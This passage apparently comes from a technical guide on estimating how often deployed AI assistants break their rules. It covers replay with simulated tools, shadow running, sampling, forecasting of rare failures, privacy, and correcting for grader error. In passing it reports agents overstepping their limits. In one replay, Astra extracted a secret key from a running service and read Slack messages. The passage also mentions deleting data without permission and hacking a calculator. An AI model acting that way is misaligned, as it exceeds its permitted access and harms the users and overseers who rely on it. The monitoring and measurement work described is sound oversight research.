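Replay is much harder for agents, because their tools read and change things outside the conversation. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls that edit files or contact other services. Those files have changed by the time of the replay, and it is often impossible to rebuild their exact earlier state. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm that the test is supposed to predict.

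Williams and colleagues had another language model play the part of the tools. When the candidate model issues a command, the simulator writes a plausible result. To make its answers realistic, they gave it four kinds of help:

- the original conversation, so that an identical command can return the identical result
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which the simulator can safely run commands
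- a database of past tool calls and their results
- read-only access to network services

They then gave another model two versions of the same final turn, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. If the simulation were perfect, the judge would pick wrongly half the time. The simulated version passed as real in 11.6% of comparisons without the extra help and in 49.5% with all of it.

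That test used about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, all of them sessions for which the company had the full state of the code. Few outside companies keep such complete records. In later tests with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, the simulated version won about 42% of the time for both GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra. The simulations are still fairly realistic by this measure, though the newer judge seems to detect differences that the earlier one missed.

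Simulated tools can still support useful forecasts. Replay predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take severe unwanted actions, such as deleting data without permission, more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw an increase of similar size when its employees began using the model. In the Astra replay, the monitor flagged 34 severe actions, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks. In one of the 34, a user had asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra extracted a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages, but the tools were simulated, so no real key was exposed.

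The shop can easily replay an order lookup if the log recorded what the lookup returned. If the replay queried the live database instead, the assistant might see that the kettle had already gone back to the warehouse, which would change the answer to the refund question. Replaying a refund is harder because it requires a simulated tool that reports success without moving any money.

### Replaying public conversations

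Outside auditors don't have ChatGPT's logs, and a company launching its first assistant has no logs at all. Williams and colleagues therefore tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for agreeing to have their chats released.

The team replayed 100,000 of these WildChat conversations through GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The resulting forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private traffic. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would do better in a category 63.9% of the time, modestly better than guessing. An auditor could use WildChat to learn which failures are common and which are rare, but shouldn't rely on it to confirm that a failure rate is below a fixed limit.

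External auditors usually can't see a model's full reasoning. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for deceptive and similar behavior from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be chance. The effect was larger for some categories. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, ran the analysis on more models and found that errors for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled without the reasoning, as one might expect, since the grader has to know what the model was unsure about.

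WildChat also contains little of what people now use agents for. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were a single greeting. Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times larger in the six categories most closely tied to agents, such as lying about tools, than in the rest.

The shop would learn very little about refund promises from these chats. Its old emails and chats between customers and human staff would make better prefixes for a first launch, because they include messages from angry customers with broken kettles.

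### Shadow running and gradual rollout

*Shadow running* sends each live request to both the old and new versions but shows the user only the old version's reply. *Gradual rollout* starts with a canary release, then gives the new version to more and more users if nothing goes wrong.

| Method | Who receives the new replies | Main advantage | Main weakness | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Nobody | Many cases quickly, on identical inputs for every candidate | Old traffic, and tools that need simulating | Comparing versions and retesting after each fix |
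| Shadow running | Nobody | Current requests, documents and data | Cases arrive only as fast as customers do | Answers that depend on stock, prices or order status |
| Gradual rollout | Some users | Shows how people respond and what happens next | Failures reach real people | Changes that alter how people use the product |

Shadow running doesn't require reconstructing an earlier state, because the new version reads the same order database at nearly the same moment as the old one. It shares replay's other main limitation, which is that the customer's next message responds to the old assistant, not the new one. The shop would also have to block or simulate any tool that changes something when the new version calls it, or one request could produce two refunds.

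Gradual rollout is the only one of the three methods in which people react to the new version. If the shop starts accepting photos of damaged goods, its old conversations contain no photos, and neither replay nor shadow running will show what customers send or how they argue when the assistant misjudges a crack. But gradual rollout is a poor way to discover irreversible harm. Replay can miss such harm too. OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure behavior rarer than about one message in 200,000, so the worst failures still require deliberately hostile tests.

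A careful team would normally replay conversations first, add shadow running if its data change quickly, and then release in stages. OpenAI took a similar approach with Astra internally. It required the model to pass alignment tests before internal use, then restricted the initial deployment before letting more employees use it as a coding agent. Automated monitors watched the model's actions and alerted people who could stop it.

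The shop's manager can also use the replay forecast to decide when to stop a rollout. If the forecast is that the new assistant will promise refunds in 1% of the replies where the rule applies, the first 200 such replies should contain about two promises. With a correct forecast, eight or more would occur by chance only about once in a thousand rollouts. A manager who sees eight should therefore return to the old version and find out whether the replay was unfaithful or the customers have changed.

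## Drawing a sample of real interactions

Once the new assistant is live, the kettle shop's manager needs to know how often it breaks its rules with real customers. Nobody has time to read every conversation, so the manager has to choose a sample. A badly chosen sample can make the estimate wrong by a factor of ten, even if someone grades the transcripts carefully.

### Choosing the unit

The manager can sample replies, conversations or customers. Under both refund rules, breaches are counted by conversation, so the natural choice is to sample conversations and read each one to the end. Sampling replies and then counting the conversations they came from would overrepresent long conversations, because a conversation with 40 replies is ten times as likely to be selected as one with four.

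Unhappy conversations also tend to be longer. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) analyzed about 36,000 turns from a coding assistant used by Google's developers. Conversations in which the developer sounded negative averaged about ten turns, versus about four for neutral ones. A random sample of turns from that log would therefore overrepresent the conversations that went badly.

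Because Williams and colleagues graded single replies, their ChatGPT rates can't show how many conversations or people had a problem.

### Deciding what to leave out

A sample can only represent the traffic it comes from, and Anthropic, like OpenAI, excludes much of its traffic. In a pilot that let outside researchers study how people use Claude, it excluded all Team, Enterprise and API customers, according to the *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026). For Claude Code, Anthropic sampled only consumers who had agreed to let it use their data to improve its models.

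Nam and colleagues kept only developers who had made more than ten requests, about the median, to exclude people who were just trying the tool out. That makes sense for a study of regular users, but an audit with the same cutoff would lose about half the users, including most newcomers.

OpenAI dropped chats with attachments because its software couldn't process them. The same decision would hurt the shop much more, since a customer whose kettle arrives cracked is likely to send a photo.

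The manager can work out how much an exclusion might matter. If a share $e$ of conversations is missing, the overall rate is

$$r = (1-e)\,r_{\text{included}} + e\,r_{\text{excluded}}.$$

Suppose 20% of refund conversations have attachments, and the assistant breaks the rule in 0.5% of the others. The overall rate would exceed the manager's 1% limit if the rate in the excluded conversations were above 3%. That is quite possible since they include most of the photos of broken kettles, so the manager should grade at least a few of them by hand.

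The sampling period also matters, because weekends, sales and faulty batches change what customers ask. Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.4 for two weeks, starting a week after its release. They had chosen those dates in advance, so nobody could pick a favorable week afterward.

### Why complaints are not enough

Reading complaints takes less work than sampling, and any team should do it. OpenAI notes, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025), that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so a sudden run of them is a useful warning. But the number of thumbs-downs is a poor estimate of how often things go wrong, mainly because so few people rate anything. The developers in Nam and colleagues' data rated 0.6% of turns, and 2% of conversations contained a rating. If the shop's customers also rated 0.6% of replies, 100 unauthorized refund promises would receive less than one rating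 on average.

That rating might well be a thumbs-up, because a customer who has just heard that the money is on its way has no reason to complain until it fails to arrive. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem with conversations in which Claude could distort a person's beliefs, value judgments or actions. Among conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such distortion got a thumbs-up more often than the baseline.

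Trends in feedback are also hard to interpret. Sharma and colleagues found that such conversations became more common in the feedback data between late 2024 and late 2025, but they couldn't tell whether Claude's behavior had changed, people had come to trust it more, or different people had started leaving feedback.

Nam and colleagues got more information by using a model to classify the mood of each developer's next message. This produced a positive or negative signal for about 8% of turns, and the model's labels matched human ones 75% of the time. The method still measures how developers feel about an answer, and they can be happy with one that is subtly wrong.

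Social media companies have the same difficulty with reports of harmful posts. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam et al., 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the share of views going to content that breaks its policies. Confirmed user reports correlate only weakly with that share, partly because people don't report forbidden content they went looking for.

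### Uniform or weighted sampling

In a uniform sample, every conversation has the same chance of selection, so the share of sampled conversations with a breach directly estimates the share in all traffic. This method is simple and hard to get wrong, but if breaches are rare, graders spend most of their time on conversations without one.

Checking only the interactions where a breach seems likely finds more breaches but can't show how often they occur overall. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) compared statistical sampling with methods that seek out failures, using 50 to 800 test cases on models that work with code. Sampling was the most reliable way to estimate accuracy, while the failure-seeking methods found failures earlier.

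A team can get some of both benefits by *stratified* sampling, which divides the traffic into groups and samples each at its own rate. Suppose a large retailer has a million conversations, and a cheap filter, such as a search for "refund" and "money back," flags 2% of them. The retailer grades 1,000 flagged conversations and 2,000 of the rest:

| Group | Conversations | Graded | Breaches found | Estimated breaches in the group |
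|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 20,000 | 1,000 | 100 (10%) | 2,000 |
| Unflagged | 980,000 | 2,000 | 2 (0.1%) | 980 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 3,000 | 102 | 2,980 (0.30%) |

Dividing 102 breaches by 3,000 conversations would give 3.4%, more than eleven times too high. Ignoring breaches in the unflagged group would give 0.2%, which is too low because about a third of the estimated breaches are in that group.

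Most of the uncertainty comes from the two unflagged breaches. With only two cases, the true breach rate among unflagged conversations could plausibly be from 0.012% to 0.36%, or about 120 to 3,500 conversations. The flagged group's total is much more certain, at roughly 1,600 to 2,400. The retailer would have gotten the most precise overall rate by grading about 500 flagged conversations and 2,500 unflagged ones, but it would then have had only half as many breaches to learn from.

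A uniform sample of 3,000 would have contained about nine breaches, with a margin of error about 40% wider. The retailer could also treat conversations that drew complaints as another group, grade all of them, and sample the rest.

Pinterest gives each item its own chance of selection instead of using a few groups. The weight of item $j$ is

$$w_j = C_j\,(s_j + \varepsilon),$$

where $C_j$ is the number of views, $s_j$ is a risk score from another model and $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. The chance of drawing an item is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. When calculating the rate, Dobi and colleagues divide each drawn item's contribution by that chance, so an item with ten times the chance of selection counts for a tenth as much.

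The constant $\varepsilon$ gives every item some chance of selection, even one with a score near zero. This is necessary because reweighting cannot recover what a group contained if the group had no chance of selection. Because the calculation corrects for the scores, a worse scoring model mostly makes the estimate less precise rather than biased.

Unequal weights have a cost when a team uses one sample to check many rules. A common measure of that cost is the effective sample size,

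$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i a_i\right)^2}{\sum_i a_i^2},$$

where $a_i$ is the number of conversations that each graded one stands for. In the retailer's sample that is 20 for a flagged conversation and 490 for an unflagged one, so $n_{\text{eff}}$ is about 2,080. For a failure that has nothing to do with the filter, such as a wrong delivery date, the 3,000 graded conversations are worth only about 2,080 random ones.

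Sending people fewer of the cases where a model already predicts their ratings well doesn't always reduce the number of human reviews by much. In *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026), the calculated reduction was at most 12.9%, even when the model was far better on one group of cases than on the other.

### How many cases to grade

If a failure occurs with probability $p$ in each case, the chance that a sample of $n$ independent cases contains at least one is $1-(1-p)^n$, the same formula as for at least one departure in a conversation. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 cases has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of 1,000. A 95% chance requires a sample of about 30,000.

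| True rate | Chance of at least one in 1,000 cases | Cases for a 95% chance of at least one | Cases to measure the rate to within a fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Over 99.99% | 300 | 9,500 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | 3,000 | 96,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 30,000 | 960,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 300,000 | 9.6 million |

The numbers in the last column are much larger because the precision of a rare rate depends on how many failures the sample contains, and a margin of 20% requires nearly 100 failures. To measure ChatGPT's rate of unsafe self-harm replies with that margin, OpenAI would need about 2.6 million turns instead of 700,000.

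The failure rate can be above zero even when a sample contains no failures. If 3,000 cases contain none, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 0.1%, found by solving $(1-p)^{3000} = 0.05$. At that rate, a sample of 3,000 would contain no failures only 5% of the time. For a sample of $n$ cases, the upper limit is approximately $3/n$.

The shop has about 100 conversations a week that mention refunds. To show that fewer than 1% of them contain an unauthorized promise, the manager needs a sample of about 300 with no breaches, or about three weeks' worth. A sample with one breach would need about 475 conversations to support the same claim.

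Only cases where the rule applies count toward these totals. If 2% of the shop's replies concern refunds, 3,000 random replies contain about 60 relevant ones. If none of those 60 breaks the rule, the upper limit is about 5%, not 0.1%.

Population size matters little. Sampling without repeats multiplies the variance by $(N-n)/(N-1)$, where $N$ is the population size and $n$ is the sample size. Grading 3,000 conversations out of 10,000 cuts the variance by 30%, but grading 3,000 out of a million cuts it by only 0.3%. Reviewing 1% of traffic is therefore far too little for a small company and may be more than a large one needs.

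### OpenAI's threshold for new kinds of failure

Williams and colleagues also wanted to test whether GPT-5.4 had introduced any new kind of misbehavior in ChatGPT. This is harder than counting a known kind, because a single example may not be enough to reveal a new pattern. They assumed the audit would need ten occurrences among about 700,000 turns.

They allowed for up to ten new types and accepted a 5% chance of missing any of them, which leaves 0.5% for each type. The detectable rate $\theta$ is the one at which a type would occur fewer than ten times with that probability:

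$$\sum_{k=0}^{9}\binom{N}{k}\theta^k(1-\theta)^{N-k} = 0.005, \qquad N \approx 700{,}000.$$

The threshold is 0.00286%, or about one turn in 35,000. At that rate, the sample would contain 20 occurrences on average and almost always at least ten. The audit found no new type, so the team concluded that none occurred at or above this rate in the traffic it had sampled.

That conclusion assumes that the audit always catches a type that occurs ten times, and its success with calculator hacking is only weak evidence of that. If the audit recognized only half of the occurrences, the threshold would double to about 0.0057%. At a billion replies a day, even a behavior just below the published threshold would occur about 28,000 times daily.

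### When cases are not independent

Because departures cluster, grading ten replies from one conversation gives less information than grading ten from different conversations. If each conversation contributes $m$ replies and the correlation between them is $\rho$, the variance grows by a factor of

$$1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

With ten replies per conversation and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 2.8. A sample of 10,000 replies is then about as precise as 3,600 independent ones, and the true margin of error is about 1.7 times as wide as the usual formula gives. The team could have gotten the same precision by grading one reply from each of 3,600 conversations.

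Turns by the same person can be correlated too. Nam and colleagues' 36,000 turns came from 372 developers, an average of about 97 each. They chose 372 developers to get a margin of error of five percentage points, but that margin applies to shares of developers, not of turns. If turns by the same developer had a correlation of even 0.05, the 36,000 turns would give only as much information as about 6,200 independent ones. A team that doesn't know the correlation can estimate the margin by repeatedly redrawing whole conversations, or all of a customer's conversations together, from its sample and measuring how much the rate varies.

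### Failures too rare to sample

A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations probably won't appear in a sample of a million. Researchers have developed ways to estimate such risks from the model's responses to chosen prompts.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured how likely each of several hundred prompts was to produce a particular unwanted reply. That probability can be tiny but nonzero. They then used the ten riskiest prompts to forecast the highest such probability in a much larger set. The method assumes that $-\log Q(n)$ shrinks by a constant factor each time $n$ grows tenfold, where $Q(n)$ is the highest such probability among $n$ prompts.

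Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the reply, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. The logarithm of the probability has shrunk in magnitude by a third, from −6 to −4. If it shrinks by a third again with each tenfold increase in prompts, the riskiest of 10,000 will have a chance of about one in 460, and the riskiest of 100,000 about one in 60.

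Jones and colleagues tried this with model-written prompts that asked for instructions for making dangerous substances. When they used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. This is accurate enough to warn a company of a coming failure, but not to check whether failures stay within a tolerated rate. The method assumes that future prompts will resemble the tested ones, and a popular new way around the model's rules would break that assumption. Jones and colleagues also tested it only for deployments up to a thousand times larger than the evaluation.

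Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimate the probability for a single prompt more cheaply. They alter the model's internal activity to make an unsafe version that misbehaves often, draw $k$ replies from it, and correct for the alteration:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i).$$

Here $p(x_i)$ and $q(x_i)$ are the probabilities that the real and the unsafe model would write reply $x_i$, and $h(x_i)$ is 1 if a judge calls the reply harmful and 0 otherwise. If the unsafe model is 100 times as likely as the real model to write a harmful reply, that reply gets a weight of 1/100. This is called *importance sampling*, and it uses the same logic as Pinterest's weights. It matched ordinary repeated sampling with a tenth to a twentieth as many replies.

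The method requires the model's weights, so a business that accesses its model through an API can't use it. The judge's mistakes also carry over into the estimate. Angell and colleagues tested fairly small open models on single questions, without written reasoning or long conversations.

Importance sampling also depends on the unsafe model failing in the same ways as the real one. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tested this on programming tasks by checking how many of the real model's faulty programs also appeared in the amplified samples. When few did, importance sampling usually gave a failure rate far below the one from direct counting, but sometimes the estimate was far too high because a single rare failure dominated the total.

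An accurate estimate of the chance of a harmful answer to one prompt may be of little use for predicting the chance for the next. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each of 309 questions 25 times without trying to trick the target model. For one question about spreading xenophobia, the chance of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19% under the worst rewording. They could still use a sample of the prompts to predict the worst case among the rest, but all the prompts were rewordings of the same questions, which made this easier than predicting what real users will ask.

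### Privacy and what reviewers can see

Customers tell assistants about their health, debts and families, often without expecting a person to read it. The usual ways of protecting them each hide something from the reviewer:

| Protection | What the reviewer sees | What the reviewer can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Consent: use only conversations from people who agree | Full conversations | Everyone else, whose conversations may differ |
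| De-identification: remove names, accounts and order numbers | The remaining text | Whether staff had approved this order's refund, or whether ten breaches involved one customer |
| Aggregate analysis: a model reads the conversations and reports totals | Categories, descriptions and counts | Individual conversations, small groups and most classification errors |

De-identification interferes least with grading if the software replaces the identifiers for each customer and order with a consistent code. The grader can then see that two conversations involve the same order, and a separate lookup can show whether staff had approved the refund.

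The best-documented aggregate system is Anthropic's, described in *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). A model summarizes each conversation without private details, then the software groups similar summaries and discards groups with too few conversations or accounts. A model then describes each remaining group, and another check removes descriptions that still contain private information. Analyzing 100,000 conversations this way cost about $49.

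Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio can't prove a behavior is absent and isn't useful for finding a single extreme case. If the minimum group size were 50 conversations, for example, the roughly 26 unsafe self-harm replies in OpenAI's sample would not appear.

The groups are also a poor basis for estimating rates. Anthropic, which has renamed the system Anthropic Insights, cautions that the descriptions tend to exaggerate problems and that two runs on the same data produce different groups. A model asked what the assistant did wrong will find something in nearly every conversation. For rates, Anthropic recommends fixed categories, and any question about problems needs an option for "nothing notable." The shop could ask whether the assistant promised a refund, with "yes," "no" and "refunds didn't come up" as the choices.

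Someone still has to check that the model answers such questions correctly, which is difficult when nobody is allowed to read the conversations. In Anthropic's pilot, the outside researchers first tried their questions on WildChat, where they could compare the answers with the text. Anthropic reports that some questions worked well there but gave misleading categories on Claude traffic, because WildChat contains more casual and creative use.

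Aggregation doesn't guarantee privacy either. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) shows with synthetic medical chats that layered protections like Clio's can still leak private details. However, privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify people from the pilot's results and failed.

When Anthropic uses Clio to investigate misuse, it drops the minimum group sizes, and a small number of authorized staff can trace results to individual accounts. The shop can't rely on grouping to protect privacy either, because 100 refund conversations a week are too few to keep customers anonymous that way, and the manager has to see the exact words to decide whether they amount to a promise. The shop could tell customers that staff may review chats, let them opt out, remove identifying details, and give only one or two people access to the sample.

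## Judging the sample and correcting for the judge's errors

Once the kettle shop's manager has a sample of conversations, someone has to decide which ones contain an unauthorized refund promise. Two careful people will disagree about some of them, and a model that grades thousands will make mistakes that nobody notices. When such promises are rare, wrongly flagging a small share of the other conversations can make the measured rate several times too high.

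A sound procedure looks like this:

1. Write a *codebook*, which gives each rule a definition, decided borderline cases and worked examples.
2. Have two people grade the same items without consulting each other.
3. Measure how well they agree, and revise the codebook where they don't.
4. Test a model grader on human-graded items that it has not seen.
5. Let the model grade the full sample, and have people check part of its work.

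### Agreement between two people

The shop's table of rules is already most of a codebook, since it lists borderline cases and defines a breach for each rule. For the career-reflection agent, Nepal and colleagues had two coders label the same 40 messages, compare their answers and revise the codebook. The coders then labeled 200 new messages independently. Agreement on the first 40 would have been a poor test, because the coders had already discussed them.

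The share of items on which two people agree can look impressive for no good reason. If each of them marked a random 5% of conversations as containing a promise, they would still agree on about 90%, nearly always that there was no promise. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of items on which they agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance.

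Suppose two people agree on 94 conversations out of 100. If each found a promise in half of the 100, kappa is 0.88. If each found a promise in only five, kappa is 0.37, because they agreed on two promises and disagreed about six. That low value reflects a real problem for someone counting promises, since the two people mostly picked out different conversations. Statisticians nonetheless often describe low values for rare codes as a flaw in kappa.

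Nepal and colleagues' coders reached a kappa of at least 0.65 on ten of the 12 labels, but only 0.34 on whether the agent had challenged the participant. For that label, the researchers also report a version of kappa adjusted for rarity, $2p_o - 1$, of 0.86, which means the coders agreed on about 93 messages out of 100. The two figures imply that both coders marked a challenge in only about two messages out of 100.

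Even reviewers who agree fairly well can miss many defects. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. Two people independently read 80 of its conversations and agreed on 90% of them, with a kappa of 0.61. One found defects in 15 conversations and the other in 9. In seven of their eight disagreements, one reader had missed a real defect. A single reader's labels are therefore an unreliable standard for testing a model.

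### Choosing a model grader

Nepal and colleagues built their answer key from the messages on which both coders agreed, which were 86% to 96% of all messages, depending on the label. They gave four models the codebook and a few worked examples, then tested them on the remaining messages. Before seeing any scores, they decided that a model would qualify as a grader only if its kappa against the answer key came within 0.05 of the coders' kappa with each other, and that they would use one mid-priced model wherever it qualified.

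GPT-5.6 Luna Pro passed on ten of the 12 labels. It failed on the labels for challenge and for whether a participant had expressed an insight, which both require working out who first raised an idea. The more expensive Claude Sonnet 5 qualified for those two. Fixing the rule in advance was sensible because, with 48 scores from four models and 12 labels, it would have been easy to find a flattering standard afterward.

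However, the answer key made the test easier than the real work because it left out disputed messages, which include many of the hardest ones. This helps explain why the mid-priced model scored 0.97 on recognizing restatements when the two people scored only 0.72 against each other. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.85 on challenge, but the key must have contained only a handful of challenges, far too few to show what share of real challenges the model would miss.

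The shop should keep the disputed conversations in its answer key and have the two graders settle them by discussion, or ask a third person. The answer key also needs enough promises to test whether the model recognizes them, but a random sample may contain very few. So the manager can search old conversations for likely promises, as long as nobody uses those conversations to estimate how common promises are.

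### How well models find violations

*Offscript*, the December 2025 test of custom instructions from Reddit, shows what can happen when nobody validates the grader first. Clark and colleagues had GPT-5 Mini write test messages and flag any conversation in which the other model seemed to break its instructions. It flagged at least one conversation for 84.6% of the 65 custom instructions. Two expert annotators then reviewed the flagged conversations. Both confirmed a violation in only 22.2%, and at least one did in 48.1%. The experts also often disagreed with each other about what counted as a violation (kappa = 0.38).

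The testing model, GPT-5 Mini, caused some of the false alarms with its own requests. One user wanted Australian spelling, but GPT-5 Mini explicitly requested American spellings and then flagged the response for using them. Clark and colleagues' annotators reviewed only flagged conversations, so the study doesn't measure how many violations GPT-5 Mini missed.

Yang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *COMPLIBENCH*, measured both kinds of mistake. They generated 318 customer-service dialogues for airlines, healthcare and insurance, and secretly changed some of the simulated agent's instructions so that it would break the official ones. This told them exactly which turns contained violations. Each grader had to say, turn by turn, which guideline applied and whether the agent had broken it. These are the ranges across the three industries:

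| Grader | Violations found | Compliant turns fully correct | Whole dialogues fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 51–57% | 83–90% | 11–18% |
| GPT-5 | 78–84% | 92–93% | 28–47% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91–95% | 88–92% | 49–57% |
| Qwen3-8B, a small model trained for this task | 87–89% | 87–89% | 39–51% |

The middle column reflects more than false alarms, because a grader also lost the point if it correctly passed a turn but named the wrong guideline. That was GPT-5's most common mistake. The researchers reviewed its errors by hand and found that it was often too strict with compliant turns, for instance by demanding exact wording when a paraphrase was allowed, and too lenient with violations that resembled acceptable behavior.

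These dialogues were harder than ordinary traffic because Yang and colleagues deliberately kept violations that another model had missed. Newer graders probably do better. But after training on 1,400 examples, the small Qwen model found more violations than GPT-5, which suggests that a grader's familiarity with the task can matter more than its general ability. Many errors involved choosing the wrong guideline, so asking the grader about one rule at a time would probably also help.

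The ordering agent's grader caught most of the problems, but its findings didn't affect the pass/fail results. Over 220 generated conversations, the grader wrote 125 notes about suspected bugs, 114 of which concerned order confirmations or the contents of the cart. It could score only understanding of the customer's intent, brand voice and personalization, and it filed 113 of the 114 under brand voice. The automatic pass/fail check didn't use those scores. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no answer or failed a fixed test, so it passed all 220. In an earlier analysis of 100 conversations, Zhang and colleagues found 23 defects by hand, while the same check found none. A team should therefore plant a few known departures from specified behavior in its sample and confirm that they show up in the final count.

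### Why most flags can be false

A grader's *sensitivity* is the share of real departures that it flags. Its *specificity* is the share of compliant cases that it passes. Suppose a large retailer has 100,000 conversations about refunds, the assistant breaks the rule in 0.5% of them, and a model grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%:

| | Conversations | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| With a departure | 500 | 450 |
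| Without one | 99,500 | 995 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,445 |

The grader flags about 1.45% of conversations, nearly three times the true rate, and only 31% of the flags are correct. Most flags are wrong even though the grader is fairly good, because conversations without a departure outnumber those with one by 199 to 1.

Overall accuracy does not show this. The grader classifies 98.96% of the conversations correctly, but a grader that never flagged anything would classify 99.5% correctly.

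### Correcting the rate

If the retailer knows the grader's error rates, it can work backward from the share of flagged conversations to the true rate. The *Rogan–Gladen* correction, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 for imperfect medical tests, does this:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{p + s_p - 1}{s_e + s_p - 1}.$$

Here $p$ is the share flagged, $s_e$ is the sensitivity and $s_p$ is the specificity. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) writes the same formula with the false-alarm rate, which makes the logic easier to see: subtract the false-alarm rate from the share flagged, then divide by the difference between the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. For the retailer,

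$$\hat\theta = \frac{0.01445 + 0.99 - 1}{0.90 + 0.99 - 1} = \frac{0.00445}{0.89} = 0.5\%.$$

But the retailer has to estimate the specificity, and a small error in it can ruin the answer. If the retailer believed the specificity was 98.5%, the top of the fraction would be −0.00055. The estimated violation rate would fall just below zero, and the retailer would report that the assistant never broke the rule.

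Estimates of specificity are usually uncertain by well over half a percentage point. Suppose people check 300 compliant conversations and find that the judge model wrongly flagged three. The estimated specificity is 99%, but the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 97.1% to 99.7%, so the departure rate could be anywhere from zero to about 1.2%. Estimating the specificity to within half a point would take about 1,500 compliant conversations.

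The correction is also useless if the grader flags nothing, because with $p = 0$ the formula can't give a positive rate, however many departures there are. Zhang and colleagues make this point about the ordering agent, whose pass/fail check reported no failures.

### Intervals that include the grader's uncertainty

Many published results give the share that a model flagged, with a margin of error that reflects only the number of cases. Grading more conversations narrows that margin, but around the wrong number. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, include the uncertainty in the correction itself. The approximate variance of the corrected rate is

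$$\frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\dfrac{s_p(1-s_p)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\dfrac{s_e(1-s_e)}{m_1}}{(s_e+s_p-1)^2},$$

where $n$ is the number of cases that the model graded, and $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the numbers of compliant and departing cases that people graded to measure its errors. Only the first term shrinks when the model grades more. In simulations with a mediocre grader, intervals around the raw rate almost never contained the true value, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

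*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction to GPT-5.4's judgments of whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar. On 164 labeled pairs, the model had a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%. To get intervals that allow for clustering within papers, the researchers redrew whole papers and the two error rates 10,000 times, recalculating the result each time.

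*Prediction-powered inference*, or PPI, skips the two error rates. People grade a random subset of the conversations, and the team subtracts the model's average error on that subset from its overall result:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{PPI}} = \hat p - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(\hat Y_j - Y_j).$$

The model's grade for conversation $j$ is $\hat Y_j$ and the human grade is $Y_j$, with 1 for a departure and 0 otherwise. Suppose people grade 2,000 of the retailer's conversations and find 10 departures, while the model flagged 29 in the same conversations. The model's rate is 0.95 percentage points too high on that subset, so the corrected rate is 1.45% minus 0.95%, or 0.5%.

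Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that PPI gives more precise estimates than Rogan–Gladen in large samples. They also examine a refinement called PPI++, which starts from the human-graded rate and adjusts it by a fraction $\lambda$ of what the model's grades suggest:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{PPI++}} = \bar Y + \lambda\,(\hat p - \hat p_{\text{cal}}),$$

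where $\bar Y$ and $\hat p_{\text{cal}}$ are the human and model rates on the human-graded subset. A good grader gets a large $\lambda$, and a useless one gets a $\lambda$ near zero.

Putting the retailer's numbers into these formulas, with 100,000 conversations graded by the model and a random 2,000 by people, gives roughly the following:

| Method | Expected estimate | 95% margin, in percentage points |
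|---|---|---|
| Model's raw rate | 1.45% | ±0.07 |
| Human grades alone | 0.5% | ±0.31 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.5% | ±0.51 |
| PPI | 0.5% | ±0.45 |
| PPI++ | 0.5% | ±0.26 |

The most precise figure is wrong. Two of the three corrections are less precise than the 2,000 human grades alone, because the model's false alarms add more noise than the extra 98,000 conversations remove. For Rogan–Gladen to match the precision of the human grades here, the model would need a specificity of about 99.6%. Lee and colleagues found something similar on a benchmark of people's preferences between chatbot answers. None of the seven model graders was accurate enough to beat human grading alone, though one was on an easier benchmark.

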